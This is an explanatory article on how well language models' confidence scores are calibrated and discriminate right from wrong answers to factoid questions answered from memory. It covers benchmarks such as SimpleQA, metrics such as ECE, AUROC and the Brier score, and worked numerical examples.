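# Calibration and discrimination in language models' answers to factual questions without tools

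## Answering factual questions from memory

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. It can answer many factual questions without a search engine or database. Some of those answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads exactly like a right one, so it helps to have a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely these scores match the share of answers that turn out right, and discrimination is whether the scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

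### Factoid questions

Factual recall is simplest to study with factoid questions, which have one short answer that anyone can check, such as a date, name, place or number. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 of these questions, selected and cleaned up from an earlier OpenAI set. The questions cover, for example, the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born (June 24, 1896) and the number of games in which Matija Radović appeared for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, during the 2017–18 season (25).

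Such questions need careful writing. For OpenAI's original set, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues wanted each question to have a single indisputable answer that would stay the same over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both fair replies, so the writer has to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in a long-running television series has to name the season. Two people answered every question independently, and the team removed those on which they disagreed. Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the remaining questions were still faulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later group of tests, also requires that Wikipedia explicitly support the answers to its questions from memory, which makes it likely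 that the fact was in the model's training data.

The focus on short answers is deliberate. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking each one is slow and open to dispute, whereas a birth date such as June 24, 1896 is either right or wrong. But good performance on short answers may not carry over to long ones, a question Wei and colleagues left open.

### Knowledge in the weights

A model without tools has only its parametric knowledge to draw on, meaning whatever it can recall from its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There is no page on Mohammed Racim in there to look up. If his birth date is present at all, it is somewhere in those numbers, and it comes out only when a prompt brings it out. The idea of treating a language model as a store of facts goes back to early systems such as BERT and ELMo; *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey,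 credits the first systematic study of it to a paper called *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*

A language model can store a fact without being able to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave a model a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before the fact and checked whether the model supplied the missing name or date in most of its attempts. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the passage, in both directions and with two phrasings for each. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four questions right. This is also a workable definition of "know" for language models, and it doesn't imply that they have an inner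 life.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the end of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested. Yet they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% even when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. The storage test is lenient, since the passage gives the model about a hundred words of prompting and developers are likely to train on Wikipedia. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

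### The long tail

According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the text that models learn from follows a steep power law, in which a small number of facts appear repeatedly and most appear infrequently. Researchers call the rare ones long-tail facts. *RPDR* (2026) defines a question as long-tail if its subject occurs no more often than a chosen threshold. For example, a question about Matija Radović's appearances for Hofstra is clearly long-tail, while one about the capital of the United States is clearly not.

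Models are more likely to make errors about facts that appear rarely in their training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that a model's accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents related to it. They estimated that the models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with few related training documents.

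Calderon and colleagues give a different picture of more recent models. They compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Much of this model's difficulty with rare facts is therefore in recalling them. It is less clear whether this holds for facts that aren't on Wikipedia. A fact that appears only on two obscure websites may well not be stored at all.

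When a model fails to recall a fact, it usually still gives a coherent answer. *RPDR*, drawing on earlier work, notes that models tend to confuse long-tail facts with more popular ones. The resulting answer is false but of the right type, such as a plausible date or a real person's name.

### Right, wrong and not attempted

Wei and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, because a test that recorded only right and wrong answers would rate a model that admitted ignorance no better than one that made something up. They give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the men's 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted. A second language model, given the reference answer, grades the responses.

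Borderline cases show that the grade depends on the answer a model commits to and hardly at all on its tone. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may also have scored, though this is not certain, is incorrect because it contradicts the reference answer, despite the hedge. Haas and colleagues later tightened the rules for replies that mention several candidates. If the reply finally settles on one, the grader judges that one. If it never settles, it counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing names. Under the same rules, when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a reply that most people would say Malia and Sasha, but that this needs double-checking, is correct.

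A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, or abstaining. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal as answering as many questions correctly as possible while abstaining when the model is not confident. However, how often a model abstains depends heavily on the prompt. Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that when the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 it added an instruction that this was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and the average abstention rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Abstention rates therefore depend partly on a model's willingness to guess and do not directly measure what it can recall.

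People in this field usually use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer given as if it were known, though the word has other uses. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, separate false claims about the world from two related faults. The first is contradicting a text that the user has supplied, for instance by misreporting a date from an article the model was asked to summarise. The second is faulty reasoning. For example, one SimpleQA Verified question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which was 30 years. A model that recalled both birth dates correctly but subtracted them wrongly would have made an error of reasoning rather than memory. Factoid questions mostly avoid both faults, because they supply no text to contradict and few of them need more than one step.

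### Why tests without search still matter

Many products built on language models can search the web. Haas and colleagues report that models score near-perfectly on this test when they have tools, while the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3% right without them. It is therefore reasonable to ask why a model's performance from memory matters.

Models are tested without search partly because a high score with search may reflect a good search engine. As Yona and colleagues point out, such a score is little evidence of whether the model could have recognised that it needed to search. This matters when searching is optional. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gives the example "What is the capital of France, and what is today's weather there?" A model can answer the first half from memory but needs a live source for the second. It will invent the weather if it doesn't search, but searching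 for everything wastes time and money. *SAAS* (2026) describes this excessive searching in search agents, which look up things the model could have answered unaided and continue after they have enough evidence.

Some evidence suggests that models can partly recognize when they lack the knowledge to answer. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could either answer a science question directly or search for missing knowledge first. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial products 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on news from two days in November 2025, which, as far as they could tell, came after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions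 and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the news questions. On the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although it could have searched.

This is a small study with one run per question, and faults in the set-up made the search behaviour of the other two products impossible to interpret. Some of the two selective models' apparent sense of their own limits is also a response to wording. They searched for 98–99% of news questions that contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but for only 77–82% of those without one. Telling textbook facts from last week's news is also about as easy as such distinctions get. The hard cases are obscure facts, whose age gives no hint as to whether the model can recall them.

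Language models can fail to give answers they know when they are also given false information. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested two open models by adding facts altered to point to a wrong answer, and looked at the questions each model answered correctly without added material. Even with permission to use its own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the right answer to only 8.2% of these questions when shown the false material, and Llama-3.1-8B to 12.0%. Llama declined to answer most of them and gave a wrong answer to only 19.9%. When the models first wrote out their own knowledge as separate notes, accuracy rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama, so at least some of the knowledge was still available despite the false material.

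Pham Van and Tran use Bayes' rule to work out that choosing better between a model's memory and retrieved material requires an estimate of how often the retrieved material is right, and evidence that bears more on one source than on the other. The size of the disagreement can't replace that evidence, because it doesn't indicate how far to trust the model's memory on a particular question. When the prompt contained false material, a standard measure of how far that material shifted Llama's output averaged 0.375 where the model's own answer was right and 0.367 where it was not. Conflicting evidence is not unusual. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question itself is unambiguous.

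Models can also rely on memory when they search the web. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, tracked every web page the agents tried to open. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of these pages were at domains that had not appeared in any earlier search, so the model had produced the addresses itself. Such addresses failed much more often than those found by searching, partly because some of the pages did not exist.

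### Right 60% of the time

In all these situations a model needs more than an accurate estimate of its average accuracy. Yona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time. That figure describes the model's overall accuracy perfectly, but it is useless to someone who wants to know Mohammed Racim's birthday, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence. If the model answers 100 questions, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 70%, it avoids the 40 wrong answers but also loses all 60 right ones. If it declines half the questions at random, it gets about 30 right and 20 wrong, which is the same proportion as when it answers everything.

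Suppose a second model is also right on 60 of the 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a 90% chance of being right, and 54 of them are. It gives the other 40 a 15% chance, and 6 of them are right. Its probabilities are as accurate as the first model's. But if it declines to answer the 40 doubtful questions, it avoids 34 of its 40 errors and gives up only 6 right answers.

Real models fall somewhere between these two, and where they fall helps explain why they still give confident wrong answers. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be unable to separate their errors cleanly from their knowledge. The rival explanation is that models could do much of this sorting but answer anyway because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If the rival explanation is right, rewarding models for saying "I don't know" should remove many errors while losing few right answers,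 whereas if Yona and colleagues are right, it would remove right answers along with the wrong ones.

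## Calibration: whether confidence matches the rate of right answers

Both models in the last example are perfectly calibrated. To define this formally, write C for the confidence score of an answer and Y for its grade, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores are calibrated if, for every value c that C takes,

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among answers with confidence c, the share of right answers is c, for every value of c. It is overconfident where the share is lower than c and underconfident where it is higher.

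The definition applies to confidence scores from any source. A model may write out a percentage, or a researcher may compute one from the model's internal probabilities or from repeated answers. The same model can be well calibrated on one of these scores and badly on another. Calibration also depends on the questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly. The larger models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low, on arithmetic, programming and story completion.

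### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Since few answers have exactly the same score, researchers usually sort them into bins and plot one point per bin. Here is an invented model's record on 100 questions:

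| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 20 | 30% | 6 | 30% | 0 points |
| 50–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|,

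where n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total, and the sum runs over the bins. For this model it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105, so its confidence is off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. Here it is about 0.119. Kadavath and colleagues consider it better motivated in theory, though less common in practice. The Brier score, another common measure, combines calibration with discrimination and so can't isolate either.

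ECE should be interpreted alongside the model's accuracy. A model that gives 100% confidence to every answer and gets 80% of them right has an ECE of 0.20, the highest possible for an overconfident model with that accuracy. On easy questions, an overconfident model will therefore have a low ECE even if it gives every answer 100% confidence.

Binning can also hide errors. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers and 50% confidence to another 50, and gets 35 right in each group. In separate bins, both groups are off by 20 points. In a single bin, the average confidence and the share right are both 70%, so the measured calibration error is zero.

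Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer answers, so chance has more effect. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers 70% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. With 1,000 answers, the difference is about 1 point. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. As a result, a small test makes a well-calibrated model look worse calibrated than it is.

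The placement of the bins also affects the measured calibration error. If a model gives confidence above 90% for nearly all its answers, bins of equal width leave the lower part of the diagram almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this, but some of them then cover a wide range of scores. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Wei and colleagues, in the SimpleQA paper, used 15 bins of equal width for one test and 30 with equal numbers for another. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

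Smooth calibration error replaces the bins with a moving average that gives the most weight to answers with nearby confidence and very little to distant ones, so a slight change in an answer's confidence can't move it into another bin. Researchers still have to choose the width of the average. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) fixed it at 0.05 to keep their results close to those from bins five points wide, and accepted slightly weaker mathematical guarantees. Small samples still need error bars after smoothing.

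### Earlier findings

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and got their clearest results on multiple-choice questions. They labeled each option with a letter and took the probability the model gave to that letter as its confidence in the option. The biggest model was well calibrated on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

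The letters were important because the probability of a right answer such as "George Washington" would otherwise be divided among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and other wordings. Accuracy and calibration both fell when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The largest model did better when judging whether a proposed answer was true or false, although it was overconfident at the extremes.

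These were mostly base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked very badly calibrated after RLHF, and explained that this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward.

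Raising a model's temperature spreads its probabilities more evenly, and a temperature of 2.5 brought the RLHF model close to calibration on three different tests. Since this single adjustment worked so well, the training had probably exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the information in its probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

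OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is a standard reference for the same pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models' probabilities for the next piece of text are typically calibrated and that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues ran two calibration tests on GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller versions of each, using factual questions without answer options. In one, they asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. All four models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy was consistently well below the confidence they stated. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated this test with questions in Chinese. Larger models were again better calibrated, and calibration improved with each increase in size among the four Qwen2.5 models, but every model was overconfident when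 it stated more than 50%.

In their other test, Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the confidence score. Accuracy rose with this share in all four models. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so it was close to calibrated on this measure, although it overstated its confidence when asked to state it.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, another model from 2024, factual questions with one right answer each. It got 48.0% right. Its stated confidence averaged 94.8%, while the agreement among its repeated answers averaged 51.3%. The 47-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy proves that stated confidence wasn't calibrated. Average agreement was close to accuracy, but that doesn't prove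 that agreement was calibrated.

### Semantic calibration

Counting repeated answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Wei and colleagues matched the text, which can count "June 24, 1896" and "24 June 1896" as different answers. Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, grouped answers by meaning and called calibration measured this way "semantic calibration".

They asked the model each question 50 times at temperature 1, so that the answers followed its own probabilities. For full-sentence answers, a second language model reduced each one to its core, such as a name or date, and on factual questions it also grouped the answers that meant the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 of 50 replies about Mohammed Racim gave June 24, 1896, in whatever wording,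 the semantic confidence would be 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

There is no obvious reason why a base model should have this property, because nothing in its training refers to the meaning of a whole answer. The model is trained to predict tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up text. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

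Nakkiran and colleagues argue that semantic calibration arises anyway because a simple change would lower a miscalibrated model's average penalty. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. If it lowered the total probability of its most likely answer, across all wordings, to 60% and raised the others in proportion, its average penalty would fall. The part of the penalty that depends on this change would go from −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. Training that minimises the penalty should produce this change if it is easy enough to learn.

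They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They then assume, with partial support from earlier theory, that a well-trained base model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it may first have to change the probability of starting with "It's" or "The". It can do that only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer, however worded. It can make these predictions without being able to identify the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model with access to such predictions throughout the answer would need only a small extra computation to make the adjustment, but they did not prove that training finds this computation.

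This theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict it after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise cross-entropy loss, or when a model reaches an answer by reasoning that it couldn't have predicted at the start.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from SimpleQA, TriviaQA (an older and easier trivia set) and two collections of mathematics problems. The models answered in a word or phrase, or in a full sentence. For mathematics only, they also answered after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought).

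Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. Earlier researchers had found that larger models were better calibrated, but used different confidence scores, such as the probabilities of lettered options or percentages the model wrote out.

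Many of the instruction-tuned models, the versions trained to act as assistants, were miscalibrated and usually overconfident. The most informative comparison was between three models descended from Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A version further trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated. Imitation training uses the same kind of objective as ordinary text prediction, but preference training does not, so changing the objective seems to harm calibration more than changing to an assistant's style.

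Instruction tuning can make calibration much worse. On the harder mathematics set, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a smooth calibration error of about 0.03 or less when it answered directly, while the instruction-tuned version had an error between 0.50 and 0.95, depending on the style of answer. Solving competition problems without any working is an unusually harsh test, so these figures shouldn't be applied to factoid questions.

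Chain of thought worsened calibration even in base models. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but often only modestly more common than the others, so these models were underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier mathematics set and overconfident on the harder one. The researchers didn't test chain of thought on trivia, so these results don't directly show how reasoning affects a model's confidence in a date or a name.

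To test the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of each model's final answers from the question alone. The original models tended to be well calibrated where this was easy to learn and poorly calibrated where it was hard, which was mostly with chain of thought. This fits the theory, but the test covered only one family of models and one set of mathematics problems.

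The o1-preview result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always ruin calibration. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train that model to reason before it answers, yet the frequency of its answers on SimpleQA roughly matched their accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning but doesn't predict miscalibration either. Text matching might also have made the model look better calibrated, because counting different wordings of the same answer separately lowers an overconfident model's measured confidence.

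Repeated sampling can understate a model's confidence when a question has several right answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. A model might answer correctly 18 times out of 20, but if it says ibuprofen 12 times and acetaminophen 6 times, its measured confidence in ibuprofen is only 60%, although its accuracy is 90%. As the number of right answers per question rose from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while the agreement among its answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The drop in agreement was nearly three times as large as in the 8-billion-parameter version, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger model having learned more of the right answers. Factoid questions mostly avoid this problem because they have only one right answer.

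### Models from 2026

Most new frontier models are available only through their developers' services, so researchers often have to rely on the confidence these models state. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) reports the newest figures, from tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 TriviaQA questions. Each model estimated its chance of answering correctly, answered, and then rated its answer.

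| Model | ECE before answering | ECE after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 ± 0.027 | 0.194 ± 0.021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 ± 0.023 | 0.077 ± 0.024 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so the difference between the two models is much larger than chance would explain. Seeing its own answer made almost no difference to either model's calibration. GPT-5.4's error is about what a model would have if it gave every answer 100% confidence and got four in five right. Claude's is much smaller, but TriviaQA is a lenient test because a model that makes few errors can't be very overconfident. In 2024, Wei and colleagues described it as too easy for the models of the time. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well calibrated the models are on long-tail facts, where models fail most often.

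Calibration on trivia also does little to predict calibration on other tasks. Kale found that Claude had a lower error after answering than GPT-5.4 on trivia, but on logic puzzles Claude's error rose to 0.472, compared with 0.286 for GPT-5.4.

On harder factual questions, the evidence is less precise but supports the same conclusion as in 2024. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used the SimpleQA confidence prompt on questions from SimpleQA and another public set, and reports that models from several families consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model said it didn't know, its confidence score was almost always near zero, so the score added little information beyond the wording of the reply.

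For the base models that researchers have been able to test, how often a model repeats an answer matches how often such answers are right. Assistants commonly overstate their confidence when asked for a percentage. These findings concern different scores as well as different models, and a model that gives an inflated percentage may still contain a better estimate.

### Calibrated text

In theoretical work on hallucination, "calibrated" has a different meaning and describes the whole distribution of text that a model produces. Roughly, a model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it produces with a given probability are, as a group, equally common in its output and in the source it learned from. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala that such models must sometimes hallucinate when they generate facts that can't be inferred from other facts.

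This doesn't apply directly to confidence scores. Suppose a model has narrowed an obscure painter's birthday down to ten equally likely dates. If it writes biographies that follow its probabilities, it will use each date a tenth of the time and be wrong in nine biographies out of ten. A confidence score of 10% for each date would also be perfectly calibrated, but a program could read that score and leave the date out. The false birthdays would disappear and the scores would remain calibrated, although the text would no longer follow the original distribution.

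The two properties are related because semantic confidence comes from the distribution of a model's answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues describe their kind of calibration as one way to measure how close that distribution is to the training data's. But a calibrated score can also come from other sources, and a model that has one doesn't have to guess.

### One answer at 70%

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives Mohammed Racim's birthday with 70% confidence. About 30 in every 100 answers with that score are wrong, and calibration doesn't show whether this answer is one of them.

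Even the 70% may be misleading for a particular question. If a model gives 70% confidence to equal numbers of answers about sport and geography, and gets 50% of the sport answers and 90% of the geography answers right, it is perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident about sport. Kale found that calibration changed little when he translated existing tests into Marathi, a language of western India, but became much worse on 201 new questions about local events and public information. The translated tests alone would not have revealed this problem.

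A reliability diagram alone doesn't show how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model whose diagram resembled one published by Nakkiran and colleagues. The simulated model's curve stayed close to the diagonal, but many of its right and wrong answers had similar confidence scores.

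## Discrimination: whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so scores can discriminate well even if all are far too high.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as one half:

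AUROC = P(R > W) + ½ P(R = W),

where R is the score of a random right answer and W the score of a random wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have the higher scores.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose models A, B and C each answer 100 questions and get 60 right, with these confidence scores:

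| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| B | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| C | 99% | 45 | 5 |
| C | 95% | 15 | 35 |

A and B are perfectly calibrated. C is badly overconfident. It is off by 9 points on half of its answers and by 65 points on the other half, so its expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.37.

B's AUROC compares each of its 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and the lower score in 15 × 5 = 75. The other 750 pairs are ties and each counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. C puts the same answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.81. For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

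The curve in the name plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold for accepting answers falls. With B's threshold at 90%, a user accepts 75% of the right answers (45 of 60) and 12.5% of the wrong ones (5 of 40). With the threshold at 30%, the user accepts every answer. If straight lines connect the origin to the first point and the first point to the second, the area under them is 0.81.

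Rescaling can repair C completely, since replacing 99% with 90% and 95% with 30% turns C into B. Learning the right replacements requires a set of graded answers, and the replacements work only as long as new questions resemble the ones in that set. Rescaling leaves the AUROC at 0.81, because any rule that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the result of every pairwise comparison. No rule of this kind can help A, because all 100 answers will still share whatever number replaces 60%. Separating A's right answers from its wrong ones requires new information about them.

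Terven and colleagues tested both kinds of change on Qwen3-14B, an open model. Their baseline took the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true and rescaled it using 500 graded answers. They also trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right, given the question and the answer. On TriviaQA, averaged over two confidence thresholds, the model answered 20.2% of the questions with the baseline, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

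Wrong answers stayed at almost the same share of all questions (4.6% and 4.5%), while right answers rose from 15.6% to 26.4%. Rescaling alone couldn't have produced this gain, because it would have left the answers in the same order. On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, the selector beat the baseline but scored worse than a system that declined every question.

### Splitting the Brier score

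The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and its grade:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (C − Y)².

Lower is better. A's score is 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24, and the same calculation gives 0.15 for B. Since both are perfectly calibrated, the difference must come from elsewhere. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, present a split of the score, due to Murphy, that locates it:

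Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate these parts, group the answers by confidence, as for expected calibration error. Then

- reliability = Σ (n/N) × (confidence − share right)²
- resolution = Σ (n/N) × (share right − overall accuracy)²
- uncertainty = accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite its name. Resolution is high when some groups of answers are right much more often than others. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy and is greatest when half the answers are right.

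| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.215 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.365 |

B does better than A entirely because of its resolution. C has the same resolution as B, but its poor calibration gives it the worst score of the three.

Confidence ratings can discriminate perfectly and still have a poor Brier score. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who gets 60% of a quiz right, rating every right answer 90% likely to be correct and every wrong answer 80% likely. Her ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, so her AUROC is 1. Yet her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.262, slightly worse than A's, although A's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Fleming and Lau suggest that more varied ratings would improve her resolution, but by the formula it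 is already 0.24, the maximum at that accuracy, because resolution depends on how she groups her answers and not on the ratings she gives each group.

Their example comes from the psychology of metacognition, the study of how people judge their own thinking. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones, from bias, which is how confident the person is overall. AUROC measures sensitivity and is unaffected by bias. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a later paper in the same field, describes this as a key advantage over simply correlating confidence with accuracy.

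Terminology varies between papers. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* defines "resolution" as a correlation between confidence and accuracy, and "discrimination" as the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. B's discrimination by this definition is 37.5 points and C's is only 2.5, even though they rank their answers identically. AUROC better measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because a difference in averages also depends on how much of the confidence scale a model uses.

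### The trade-off curve

Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the full tradeoff between right answers lost and errors avoided when a model abstains below a confidence threshold. The curve has one point for each threshold, with the share of all questions the model still answers correctly on one axis and the share it still answers incorrectly on the other.

B has three points on this curve. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong if it answers everything, 45 right and 5 wrong if it declines the questions where its confidence is 30%, and none right or wrong if it declines everything. Its utility cost, the share of right answers lost, is 25% at the middle point. A has only the two end points. It can reach a point between them by declining questions at random, but cutting its errors from 40 to 5 this way would lose seven eighths of its right answers.

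The trade-off curve is the receiver operating characteristic curve with rescaled axes. It multiplies the share of wrong answers accepted by the model's error rate, and the share of right answers accepted by its accuracy. AUROC leaves out both multipliers.

Plotting the curve also shows whether a new method has improved a model or just made it more cautious. Raising the threshold never adds errors, but it only moves the model along the same curve. Yona and colleagues argue that a method should count as an improvement if it keeps more right answers at the same error share. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained roughly meets this standard on TriviaQA at the thresholds they tested.

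### The cost of removing errors

Yona and colleagues built their simulation from 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the scores of right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution and those of wrong answers from a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution. The scores of right answers lean towards 1 and those of wrong answers towards 0, but both spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 and overlap heavily.

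They then calibrated the scores by isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency of right answers without reversing the scores' order. This lowered the smooth calibration error to about 0.014. The remaining trade-off therefore comes from the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers, not from miscalibration.

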